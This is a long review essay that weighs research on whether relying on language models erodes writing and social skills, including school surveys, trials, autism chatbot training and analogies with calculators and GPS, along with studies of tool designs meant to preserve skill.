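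In a Canadian survey that Zwaagstra and MacPherson (2026) describe in *Survey reveals troubling effects of AI use in schools*, 78.6% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said some students' take-home work was better than their work in class. Of these teachers, 90.9% said the gap was growing. Zwaagstra and MacPherson warn that students who rely too heavily on AI won't learn to write well. They may be right, but chatbots improve homework, so the gap would grow even if classwork stayed as good as before. Teachers could learn more by comparing this year's classroom essays with those from 2021.

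### Teenagers' troubles and friendships

Teenagers also take personal problems to chatbots. Glassberg (2026) reports in *Experts issue warning as teens increasingly turn to AI* that some experts call this "emotional off-loading" and worry that it keeps young people from maturing. A boy who asks ChatGPT how to answer a girl's message may never learn to handle the embarrassment of getting it wrong.

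The largest survey on young people's use of chatbots for emotional support covered 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Of those who had, 57.7% met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. They were also lonelier and felt that they mattered less to others.

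The first group was about twice as likely to have serious problems. After the researchers adjusted for loneliness, feelings of mattering, use of AI for schoolwork and demographics, the difference shrank to 26%. Most of the original gap is therefore associated with these other differences between the pupils. However, if chatbots make pupils lonelier, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm.

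Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, said the results don't mean that AI is causing these struggles. A girl who has fallen out with her friends may ask a chatbot what to do because she can't ask them. The survey questioned pupils only once, so it can't show whether the struggles or the AI use came first, and it didn't test how pupils treat other people.

News coverage has sometimes made the evidence about teenagers sound stronger than it is. RTTNews' *Teens Feel More Comfortable Talking To AI Than Talking To Real People* supports its warning about teenagers with a four-week study of adults by MIT and OpenAI, in which heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier.

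PISA provides limited evidence on whether AI use displaces asking other people for help. Pupils who didn't use AI to summarize, research or draft were more inclined to seek help than those who used it occasionally. Among users, though, those who used it weekly or daily were generally more inclined to seek help than occasional users. If AI were displacing help from other people, frequent users should be less inclined to seek help, unless they also count asking a chatbot as seeking help.

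Results from one country may not apply to another. *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a Digital Wellness Lab survey of nearly 2,850 adolescents, found that 46% of Brazilians and 36% of Americans used chatbots daily. A teenager has fewer people to ask for advice when classmates all ask chatbots instead.

### University students

Counting how often students use a model doesn't separate those who delegate their writing from those who ask for comments on it. To distinguish them, Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at a public American university where more than half of undergraduates belong to minority groups. He sorted them by how much control they kept over their ideas and how critically they judged what the model wrote:

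| Type of reliance | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Strategic: deliberate and critical use | 34.3% |
| Instrumental: use of AI as a practical tool | 30.9% |
| Dialogic: close work with AI while keeping control of the ideas | 30.4% |
| Dependent: AI does much of the thinking | 4.5% |

Only about 17 students counted as dependent. The true number could be higher, because students reported their own habits and few people like to admit relying on a chatbot to think for them. The number could also change over time, since some students said in interviews that they had started out dependent and become more strategic.

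Students who knew more about AI were more likely to use it strategically, but knowledge didn't determine how heavily they relied on it. That depended more on how useful and easy to use they found it. First-generation students, whose parents didn't go to university, relied on it more. Hossain suggests that AI gives them help that other students get elsewhere. A student whose mother is a lawyer can ask her to read an essay, and may get about as much writing practice as a student who asks AI, but a survey of AI use wouldn't record the mother's help.

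The strategic users had the lowest scores for writing outcomes. But as Hossain points out, the questions were of the form "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", so anyone who left less to the AI was bound to score lower. The students took no unaided writing test, so the survey can't show which type of reliance produces the best writers.

A randomized trial of an AI tutor covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American university. Bartanen (2026) quotes its main results in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Comparing sections of the same course, the researchers found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was larger for first-generation students.

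This trial is better evidence of cause than a survey, and it suggests that students did less of the other coursework once they had a tutor. Poorer grades in a course with a tutor are a reason to worry about learning, but they don't show that students' writing got worse, because grades combine many things and the trial covered several disciplines rather than writing. With only 30 instructors, a few strict or generous ones could also affect the result, especially in a comparison within courses.

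### Beginners and experts at work

Studies differ on whether beginners or experts do better after using AI. In the trial by David Autor and colleagues (2026), the senior patent lawyers improved, while in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial the less experienced doctors did. One possible reason is that a beginner can learn more easily from a tool that marks a spot on a screen than from one that drafts a legal document.

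Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared people by education instead of experience. They gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 a set of business documents and an email from an imaginary boss, and asked them to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The "lower-education" group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree.

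| | Lower education | Higher education |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the task, with AI | +1.24 SD | +0.83 SD |
| Gain on the questions afterwards, without AI | +0.17 SD | Small, not significant |

Without AI, the higher-education group's replies were 0.55 SD better than the lower-education group's. With AI, the gap fell to 0.14 SD. The researchers then removed the assistant and immediately asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case. Among those who had used AI, the gap was 0.20 SD. People with less education had kept only a small part of their gain.

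The follow-up was about the same case, so it shows that people hadn't simply passed on a reply they didn't understand, but not that they had become better at writing to a boss. Cruces and colleagues likewise don't treat it as a general test of skill. They also found that people who used the assistant heavily wrote good replies whether or not they put in much effort, but did substantially better afterwards only if they had also worked hard. Since people chose how hard to work, the more diligent or interested ones might have remembered more anyway.

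In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 Americans who used generative AI in hiring, which involves both writing and judging people. Recruiters had AI define the qualifications for a job, write interview questions and scoring guides, and summarize what candidates said. They believed they still made the decisions. But a recruiter who reads a summary instead of her own notes has less reason to listen closely, and may not notice when a nervous candidate gives a better answer than the summary suggests.

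Surati and colleagues report that deskilling was particularly severe among junior recruiters, although a few people had learned something from AI. For a first-year recruiter, "deskilling" probably means failing to develop a skill. She may also have little choice, because many recruiters felt that their managers or the need to work faster forced them to use AI.

The interviews give a good idea of how this could happen but can't establish how often it does. Of the 16 recruiters whose experience the paper lists, two had worked in the field for two years or less, and ten for at least a decade. Experienced people complained about beginners long before ChatGPT. The researchers didn't test the recruiters' skills, and they worded their questions about deskilling to make it easier to admit. That wording may have drawn out honest answers or encouraged people to see a problem where there was none.

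### Second-language writers and people with dyslexia

A Brazilian nurse who moves to Toronto may write excellent reports in Portuguese but poor ones in English. If she writes them in Portuguese and has a model translate them, she still does the planning and uses her professional skill, but she gets less practice in English. Whether this is overreliance depends on what she wants. If she wants to stay in Toronto, she will eventually have to explain something to a patient's family in English without a model.

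The students in the experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues wrote in their second language, but they never wrote another essay alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether second-language writers lose skill. These writers may be judged less harshly for using AI, given Glikson and Asscher's finding about apologies that AI had only translated or corrected.

The finding that heavy users lose their voice may not apply to non-native speakers either, because Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers. The nurse might feel that a polished English report sounds more like her than anything she could write herself, because her colleagues can finally see how she thinks.

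Hossain writes that models offer multilingual writers and students with disabilities that affect writing more language support than older grammar checkers do. For someone with dyslexia, this could mean more practice rather than less. A man who has avoided writing emails because of his spelling may write ten a day once a model corrects them. He would still have to decide what to say in each one, so he would get far more practice at that.

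But the same man may find a model's text especially hard to check, because he has trouble reading. If he asks the model to write the whole email, he has to read several paragraphs closely to check that they say what he means. He might do better to dictate the email and have the model correct only the spelling. To find out whether people like him gain or lose, researchers would need to measure how much they write before and after getting a model, and test their spelling and planning without it. A study that measured only the quality of the finished emails would almost certainly find a benefit.

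### Autistic and socially anxious people

The best evidence that practising with AI can improve how people deal with each other comes from a trial with autistic people. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel and Ponder) describes the randomized trial, in which Lynn Kern Koegel and colleagues at Stanford tested Noora, a chatbot that helps users practise empathetic replies. Participants were to complete ten short exercises a day, five days a week, 200 in total (Stanford University, 2025). A comparison group waited for their turn.

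This trial tested participants with a real person, unlike the experiment in which Kumar and colleagues trained people to comfort a simulated character. Before and after the four weeks, participants had a video call with a member of the research team, who made remarks that called for empathy. Independent raters scored the replies. PsyPost reports that the share of appropriate empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51% in the Noora group and hardly changed in the waiting group.

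That is a large improvement, and the random assignment makes Noora its likely cause. But the call resembled the exercises, since both required a caring reply to someone's remark. In ordinary life, a friend may not say she is upset, or may want to be left alone. The waiting group did nothing in place of Noora, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot works better than the same hours with a therapist or a patient brother.

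*Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, objects to the aim of the training. It argues that the trial treats empathy as a set of signals that non-autistic people expect, and trains only one side of the conversation. An autistic man who drives across town to fix his friend's boiler, but doesn't say "that must be so stressful", would score badly on such a test. The objection doesn't cast doubt on the improvement in replies, but it limits what we can conclude from it. If misunderstanding runs both ways, non-autistic people could practise too.

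Other tools help during a conversation instead of preparing people for one. *Using natural language processing to support digital communication* (Algahtani, 2026) tested one with 16 autistic people aged 15 to 28 for eight weeks. The tool interpreted the tone and intent of messages and simplified confusing situations. The participants' messages became clearer, and their anxiety fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. These are early results from a small study without a separate control group. They describe communication with the tool and don't show whether anyone communicated better without it.

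Chatbots may also help children with ADHD get along with other people. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomized trials, describes a trial in which reading with a chatbot improved children's control of their emotions and made them more cooperative with their parents. The chatbot did as well as professional social workers.

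A socially anxious woman may know exactly what to say at a party but be too frightened to say it, so practicing what to say may not help her much. Therapists commonly treat such fears by having people face the situations they avoid, in manageable steps. Rehearsing with a chatbot could be one of the first steps, or it could be a way to avoid the party. She might feel better that evening in either case, so whether she goes to the next party would be a more useful measure than how comfortable she feels with the chatbot.

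Noora's users practised for a few minutes a day and had a fixed number of exercises to finish. Using a companion chatbot has no set endpoint, and the chatbot rarely prompts its user to try the same thing with a person.

### Lonely people and heavy users of companions

Loneliness may lead people to companion chatbots, and the chatbots may also make them lonelier, as Folk and Dunn's year-long study suggests. If both are true of the same person, surveys will tend to exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving to a new city makes a woman 1 point lonelier on some scale. For every extra point of loneliness, she talks to a chatbot for half an hour more a day, and every extra half hour adds 0.2 points of loneliness because she goes out less:

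total rise in loneliness = 1 + 0.2 × total rise in loneliness = 1.25

Compared with someone who hadn't moved, she would be 1.25 points lonelier and talk to a chatbot for nearly 40 minutes more a day. Giving up the chatbot would remove only 0.25 points of that loneliness, so a researcher would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to it. It would also be wrong to conclude that she uses the chatbot only because she is lonely.

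What a chatbot user stands to lose depends on age and history. A woman who had good friends for thirty years before moving away from them probably knows how to make more, but she may get out of practice. A shy fifteen-year-old who confides only in a chatbot may never have had any practice at making friends. He could be in more danger than she is, even if they are equally lonely and spend the same number of hours talking to a chatbot. Surveys that measure only hours and loneliness can't distinguish between them.

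### Are the groups really different?

Reports that AI helps one group "but not" another often rest on a statistical mistake. Suppose a trial finds that an assistant raises senior lawyers' later scores by 0.30 SD and junior lawyers' by 0.10 SD, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.12. The seniors' gain is statistically significant and the juniors' isn't. To find out whether the two gains differ from each other, researchers have to test the difference directly:

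(0.30 − 0.10) ÷ √(0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ 1.2

This is well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the assistant may have helped both groups equally. The numbers are invented, but the same caution applies to the patent lawyers and to the Argentines with more and less education. A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in the other does not show that AI affects them differently.

A trial needs about 3,200 people to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between the effects on two equally large groups, four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of the same size. Few of the trials so far have come close to that number.

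Researchers can divide people by age, sex, education, experience, confidence and other traits. If they make 20 independent comparisons and none of the differences is real, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Cruces and colleagues guarded against this by registering their definition of the two education groups in advance. The larger effect that Zhao and colleagues found among long-standing ChatGPT users would need confirmation in another trial.

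Lira and colleagues looked for differences between groups and found no clear sign that only some benefited from practising cover letters with AI. That doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. But a teacher with only these studies to go on would have little basis for banning a model for weak writers and allowing it for strong ones, and would learn more by asking each student to write a page without it.

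## Does it matter if these skills fade?

A solicitor in 1960 could probably add up a column of fees in his head and drive across an unfamiliar county with a paper map. Many solicitors today can't do either, and their clients don't mind. People have always lost skills as tools replaced them, and few would give up the tools to get the skills back. Writing could be the next skill people lose this way.

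People who always have a model available might never feel the loss of these skills, just as poor eyesight does little harm to someone who wears glasses all day. By the same reasoning, tests of people's writing without a model measure an ability they will rarely need. People can also use the time they save for other things. A nurse who has a model write up her notes could spend the extra half-hour with patients and become a better nurse.

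People who lose an old skill to AI don't automatically gain a new one, even when AI lets them do new kinds of work. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants took on data-science tasks. Those with generative AI did the tasks better than those without it, but were worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved.

### Socrates on writing

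People who think the worry is overblown often point out that Socrates said the same about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, he tells a story in which the god Theuth offers letters to Thamus, the king of Egypt, as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that they "will produce forgetfulness" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), because people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory. He adds that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so seem wise when they are not.

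This prediction comes from a story, with no evidence about anyone's memory, but it may have been partly right. In a personal essay for the MIT Comm Lab, a fellow who coaches engineers in writing points out that people used to memorize entire epic poems. Most of us would say that writing was worth the loss, but it was still a loss, and the next exchange may not be as good.

A language model can compose text for the writer, whereas writing only stores what someone has already thought and put into words. Socrates' other complaint, that a written text can't answer questions, doesn't apply to a chatbot. But Thamus's complaint about false wisdom applies more strongly, since a student can now hand in a learned essay on a book she hasn't read.

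### Calculators

The evidence on calculators is much better. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies of school pupils. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons did better in tests that allowed them. When the tests didn't allow them, weaker pupils of all ages and average high-school pupils still calculated better than pupils who had learned without calculators. For other pupils it made no difference. Problem solving improved in every grade.

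These pupils had calculators alongside ordinary mathematics lessons, so they still learned arithmetic. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, calculators help as long as teachers also teach mental methods. Hembree and Dessart's earlier analysis of 79 studies found gains in every grade except the fourth, when children are about nine. Ellington had too little data to say whether pupils kept their skills over time, so we can't learn much from the calculator studies about skill loss through disuse.

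A calculator also does less of the work than a chatbot. A pupil using one to find out how many coaches a school trip needs must still decide to divide the number of children by the number of seats and round up. A chatbot can do all this from the wording of the question. The Turkish pupils who practised with an open chatbot later did worse in their exam. In writing, the closest equivalent to a calculator is probably a spellchecker.

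### Satellite navigation

Drivers used to practise finding their way every day, but many now leave it to GPS. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) estimated how many hours each of 50 young drivers in Montreal had used GPS, then had the drivers find objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

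Drivers with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of the maze. The correlation with map scores was −0.22, so GPS experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in those scores. GPS experience had no significant link to six of the 11 measures.

Three years later, 13 of the drivers were tested again. Those who had used GPS more since the first tests tended to have declined more on three of the 11 measures, including map drawing. Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline. They argue that if poor navigators simply used GPS more, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction as worse, and they didn't. But these ratings didn't reliably reflect the drivers' ability. In one maze, they weren't significantly related to any measure. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the test of spatial memory.

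Other studies only partly confirm the finding. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18:

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| People's own ratings of their sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
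| Finding the way | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

In a review of research on GPS use, 69% of the studies were judged to have a moderate to high risk of bias. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Of the six experiments that gave people a GPS device, two found better knowledge, two found worse and two found no change. We would expect this pattern if people who get lost easily rely more on GPS, but the experiments tested what people learned on a particular journey, not whether years of use had changed them.

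In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024), Yavuz, He and colleagues had about 820 Americans study a map and then steer a boat in a phone game. They measured reliance on GPS with most of the questions from Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire, and people who relied on it more did no worse in the game. The game tests how efficiently people follow a map, not how well they remember landmarks, so this result and Dahmani and Bohbot's could both be right.

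GPS may do little harm because people who use it still get plenty of practice at navigating. The 249 people in *How is GPS used?* used it less in places they knew, and most often to check journey times and traffic. Those who depended on it more were worse navigators, but again, they may have depended on it because they navigated poorly. Someone who has a model write all her letters gets much less practice at writing than most of these people got at navigating.

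A driver also chooses where she is going and knows when she has arrived, but a woman who asks a model for a letter to her landlord may not have decided whether she wants the damp repaired or the rent reduced. If the model chooses for her, she may not notice that the letter asks for something she would not have chosen.

### Could people stop writing altogether?

The palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept their accounts in a script called Linear B. When the palaces collapsed around 1200 BC, the script went out of use, and people around the Aegean didn't write again for centuries. In *A Perishable Ability?*, Cunha (2025) argues that a society can abandon writing once it stops being useful, and that language models could make it useless for most people. They might still read, and a few professionals, mostly creative writers, might still write.

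The Mycenaean case is a poor parallel for this. Only a small group of palace clerks wrote Linear B, and when the palaces fell, nobody needed their records. Today much of the world's population can write, and people want more text than ever. The collapse is more relevant to Cunha's second scenario, in which only a few professionals can write. The skill would then depend on the institutions that employed them, as Linear B depended on the palaces.

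Cunha also expects speech transcription to replace writing. But a woman who dictates a letter to her landlord still has to decide what to ask for and what to say first, so she loses practice only at typing and spelling. Cunha's comparison with self-driving cars rests on a forecast that people may forget how to drive, not on evidence that they have.

The article also includes a conversation with ChatGPT from September 2023. ChatGPT's first response was that a complete loss of writing ability was unlikely. Cunha then asked for two paragraphs arguing that people might lose their writing skills, and writes of the result, "I could not agree more." Neither response is evidence about whether people will lose these skills, because ChatGPT will generate arguments for either side on request.

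Cunha accepts that the idea of a world without writers may sound exaggerated and that people may not see that outcome as a problem. A partial decline is much more plausible, because the skill would disappear only if schools stopped teaching children to write, and Cunha gives no sign that they plan to.

### Skills and basic mental abilities

Even losing all skill at writing wouldn't necessarily make a person less intelligent. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. A skill is something a person learns through practice, such as arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic abilities are general capacities that many skills draw on, such as selective attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it).

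Cash and colleagues expect that people who leave all the practice of a skill to AI will learn it less well or lose it. One of their main examples of loss is the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have other possible explanations. They are less worried about basic abilities such as memory, because these seem hard to change. People who train on a memory task usually get better at that task without improving their memory in general. If practice has so little effect on these abilities, going without it may not weaken them much.

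A manager who hasn't written a report for ten years may struggle to organize one but still follow a complicated argument in a meeting, because she uses her attention and working memory all day. Since she still has those abilities, she could presumably learn to write reports again, so her loss would be less serious than it looks.

This reasoning isn't conclusive. Daily life may already exercise an adult's attention so much that a few hours of training add nothing, but years of handing most mental work to AI could still weaken it. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling, as an exception, does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, so they leave open whether heavy AI use over many years, or in early childhood, could affect those abilities. The argument is therefore least reassuring for young children.

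### Writing as a way of thinking

A man starts a letter to the council opposing a new road. By the third paragraph he realizes that he objects only to the lorries that will use it at night, so he asks for a night-time ban on them instead. If he had asked a model for a letter opposing the road, he would probably have got a good one and never found this out.

People who value writing as a way of thinking have cases like this in mind. The writer for the MIT Comm Lab adds that even dry technical writing is practice at explaining things, a skill people also need when they train a new colleague or tell someone how they have been hurt. Those conversations are harder to hand over to a language model.

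An experiment by Melumad and Yun, described by Cash and colleagues, gives some support to this view. People learned about a topic using either Google or an AI, then advised a friend about it without help. Those who had used the AI had learned less, and their advice was shorter and less helpful. The explanation Cash and colleagues report is that Google users had to pull together several sources themselves, while the AI did this for the others. But the experiment is evidence about searching and summarizing, and doesn't show that people have to write in order to think.

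People can also work out what they think in other ways. The man might have discovered his real objection by talking to his neighbour, or to a chatbot that asked what exactly bothered him. Many texts, such as a request to cancel a gym membership, involve no such discovery. The argument is strong for writing that people do before they have made up their minds, which includes much school and university work, but it is a poor reason to write every email without a language model.

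### Judging what a model writes

Someone who can't write well may be less able to tell when a model has written badly. In arithmetic, for example, the Education Endowment Foundation recommends that pupils estimate 4271.3 × 289.6 as 4000 × 300, or 1.2 million, before using a calculator. A pupil who has done this will know she has pressed a wrong key if the display shows about 123,000.

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) showed that college students can use a calculator uncritically. They programmed an on-screen calculator to show wrong answers, some of them 15% too high. A letter from a language model is harder to check than a calculation, because the user has nothing to compare it with unless they already have an idea of what a good letter would contain.

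One reply is that people can judge things they can't make. Diners who can't cook can still tell when soup is too salty, and Cunha points out that people can read well without writing. A second model could also check the first one's work, and models keep making fewer mistakes.

This reply works for clarity and grammar, which any careful reader can judge. It works less well for omissions, which are harder to notice. A model can't check whether a letter says what the sender means unless she has told it what she means, so she has to know that herself. But planning and careful reading may be enough for her to work that out, even if she isn't good at composing sentences. If so, this is a reason to protect those two skills more than sentence composition.

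### When the model changes

A person who depends on a model also depends on the company that runs it. In 2023, according to the MIT Comm Lab essay, Replika abruptly removed romantic features that it had advertised and sold for $70 a year. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in 2025, some users missed the old model's personality, and OpenAI let them return to it if they paid $20 a month. Writing assistants could similarly become more expensive or fill up with ads, according to the essay, and people whose skills had faded would find it hard to stop using them.

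But a writer can switch companies more easily than someone attached to a particular companion. She can also use a model such as DeepSeek's, whose developer lets people download it and run it themselves. A rough calculation shows how much the risk might be worth to her:

expected yearly cost = chance of losing access in a year × hours lost if it happens

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 5% chance of losing all access to good models in a given year, and would then lose 60 hours to slow writing while she relearned the skill. Her expected loss is three hours a year. Writing without a model for half an hour a week to stay in practice would take 26 hours a year, so on these numbers the risk of losing access wouldn't justify the practice by itself.

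The answer changes if she never learned to write, because she would have nothing to relearn. It also changes if everyone in her office relies on the same model, because they would all lose it at once and nobody could help. The accounting firm that withdrew its software was in much the same position.

### Social skill within a friendship

Paying attention to a friend and finding something to say to her are part of being her friend, not only a means to an end. If the man who went to the beach instead of helping his friend move has a model write his apology, she may forgive him. But she probably wanted him to think about her morning alone with the boxes, and a model can't do that for him.

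The writer for the MIT Comm Lab makes a similar point about work, and treasures the five minutes two officemates spend asking each other whether a sentence makes sense. A model might fix the sentence faster, but the officemates would lose a conversation they value for more than the corrected sentence.

The argument that caring matters, not skill, is convincing about wording but less so about listening. If a man hurts a friend, a clumsy apology may mean more to her than a graceful one, so he could lose some of his skill with words without harming the friendship. If he cares but can't express it, a model might even bring them closer. But if he can't tell that she is still hurt, his good intentions won't help her much.

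Evidence about earlier tools that replaced mental work, such as calculators and GPS, is little help in judging whether it matters if these skills fade. It concerns mathematics and navigation, not how people treat their friends.

### Little attention from developers and lawmakers

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that the AI industry has overlooked deskilling and addiction. They searched for terms linked to different risks in documents on seven model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and in papers from leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, they found more than 2,000 on AI safety, but only ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling.

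A well-known taxonomy of AI risks, which they cite, already includes harms from the interaction between people and computers. They suggest that companies and researchers concentrate on other risks partly because the law requires it and partly because those risks are easier to detect. For example, a filter can catch an insult in a single reply, but a decline in someone's writing doesn't show up in any one conversation.

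Their count probably overstates how much researchers neglect deskilling. They searched for it with only three terms, "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and looked only at the titles and abstracts of conference papers. OpenAI's 2023 warning about "the loss of important skills" contains none of these terms. Many researchers who study skills also publish in education, psychology or medicine, which the search didn't cover. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their method gives only general trends. Even so, a better search would have to find many more papers to show that deskilling isn't neglected.

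They are less persuasive when they call the threats "immense". Their evidence for deskilling includes the Polish clinics, the EEG experiment and surveys in which people described their own thinking. They concede that most of the studies can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. But someone who doubts that the danger is so large could still think it deserves more than a handful of papers, particularly since a study of skill loss takes years.

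Governments have done little more, according to Chalkidis and Søgaard. The European Union's AI Act covers people's knowledge of AI and bans deliberate subliminal manipulation, but doesn't directly address deskilling or addiction. The one exception they name is China, whose measures include limits on usage time and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. These measures are aimed at mental health, and a time limit would do little to protect the writing skills of a pupil who can get an essay in ten seconds.

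## Which ways of using a model preserve skill?

Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to use a language model without losing skill, including rationing it, making people plan before it writes, and having it ask questions or comment instead of writing. Most studies of these methods measure how much people liked a tool, how often they revised, or how good their work was while they had it. Very few test how well people do without the tool, which would show whether a method preserves skill.

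Students' satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing what they learned. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) describes software that made biology students explain their answers and rate their confidence. Students rated it 4.1 out of 5, and 82% of those surveyed felt more confident about topics they had practised. They may have learned a lot, but students who use an open chatbot can also feel they are learning when they aren't.

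### Rationing the model

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study at the University of Minnesota in which 24 students wrote a short essay on whether to choose college subjects out of interest or for a job. Eight students had no model, eight could send a chatbot unlimited messages, and eight could send only three. Each group's average mark was between 88% and 90%, but five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access.

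Those percentages represent five people and two people. If the limit had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. The similar marks are just as inconclusive, because groups of eight can reliably reveal only differences of about 1.4 SD or more.

The groups differed in more than the number of messages. The researchers also capped replies to the limited group at 100 words and told the chatbot to give only general guidance, so these students had less text to paste in. They may have felt more ownership because they had written more of the essay.

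Christenson and colleagues suggest that the limit made students more strategic, since 35% of the limited group's requests were for major revisions. But that is only about seven requests, and "major revisions" included asking the chatbot to rewrite the whole essay. No student wrote a second essay without the chatbot. The pilot justifies a larger trial but isn't evidence that rationing protects skill.

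### Planning before the model writes

A metacognitive scaffold is a set of prompts that make people think about how they will do a task. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 297 Americans. Everyone used GPT-5.3 to write two briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work at a client company.

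For the first brief, about half the participants, chosen at random, had to state their message, their reader and what they wanted the reader to do. They then chose how to divide up the analysis and structure the text before the model wrote a draft. For the second brief, everyone used an ordinary chatbot.

The scaffold group's briefs scored 0.29 SD higher with the scaffold and 0.21 SD higher on the second task, when the group no longer had the scaffold. The group also gave the model clearer instructions on the second task. Because they still had the model, this shows that they had learned to direct it better, but not that they could write better alone. Some of the benefit might carry over to unaided writing, since knowing what a text should achieve is part of planning.

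The scaffold group spent 28 minutes on the first brief, while the others spent 16. The scaffold group's briefs were better, but its members found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful. Perhaps few people would choose such a tool if they had an easier one. For the second brief, 37% of the scaffold group copied much of the assignment's wording into a prompt, even though the best briefs could earn a £20 bonus.

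About three days later, the researchers asked what each brief had been about, and roughly half the participants replied. In the scaffold group, 65% could name the first topic and 54% the second, compared with 46% and 38% of the others. The test was very easy and the marking was lenient. An answer counted if it named either topic, so someone who remembered only the four-day week could get credit for both. The scaffold group had also spent over 11 minutes longer on the first brief, which may be why more of them remembered it.

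A simpler method is to come up with ideas before consulting a model. Kewenig and colleagues cite a more relevant test of this method, an experiment in which some students had to think of their own ideas first. They did no better at the time, but they gained the most on a later task without the model. This is one experiment, but it fits the older finding that people remember best what they produce themselves. The woman with the ruined kitchen floor could do the same by writing down what she wants from the shop before she opens ChatGPT.

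### A tool that keeps students planning

VISAR, which its developers call a "cognition-preserving" tool, shows an essay as a diagram of claims, evidence and counterarguments that students can rearrange. It can also suggest evidence, point out weak logic or generate a rough draft. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 49 students on an American writing course use it for a week on essays they had already drafted, with no comparison group.

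About 71% of the recorded actions took place in the diagram, and only 6% were requests for a new draft. The researchers conclude that students naturally choose the features that preserve thinking. But editing the text in one box and generating an entire draft each count as one action, so these percentages don't show whether the students or the model did most of the work.

An expert marked 37 of the essays. Students who asked more often for evidence, counterarguments and weaknesses made clearer claims, while those who regenerated drafts more often made weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that regenerating drafts may replace students' own reasoning. But struggling students may simply ask for more drafts. VISAR's drafts are also deliberately rough, so an essay that kept much of their text would probably score lower anyway.

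The closest thing to a test of skill was a quiz on how arguments work, which 14 students took before and after using VISAR. Their average score rose from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 8. VISAR may not have caused the gain, because the students answered the same questions both times and were taking a course that teaches the subject. The quiz is also a limited test of skill, because knowing that a claim needs evidence is easier than finding some.

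### Instructions or questions?

A model that only comments on a draft can tell the student what to change or ask questions that make her think. Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, compared these approaches over a semester with 329 students on a design and programming course. The students were writing study materials for each other, such as multiple-choice questions, and the researchers randomly assigned each student one kind of AI feedback:

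| Feedback | Example | Drafts revised | Average quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Make the wrong options more plausible | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Questions | Do the wrong options all belong to the same category? | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Both | Some of each | 27.5% | 3.75 |

Students whose feedback contained only questions revised their drafts significantly less often than students in either other group. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some considered the questions and chose not to revise, while others felt overloaded. But this group submitted half its drafts within about a minute of getting the feedback, which leaves little time for reflection.

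More revision didn't clearly lead to better work, since the differences in quality could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't test what students could do unaided, so it shows only that they act on questions less often than on instructions. Fan nonetheless groups it with other trials as evidence that an assistant's design affects what people can do without it.

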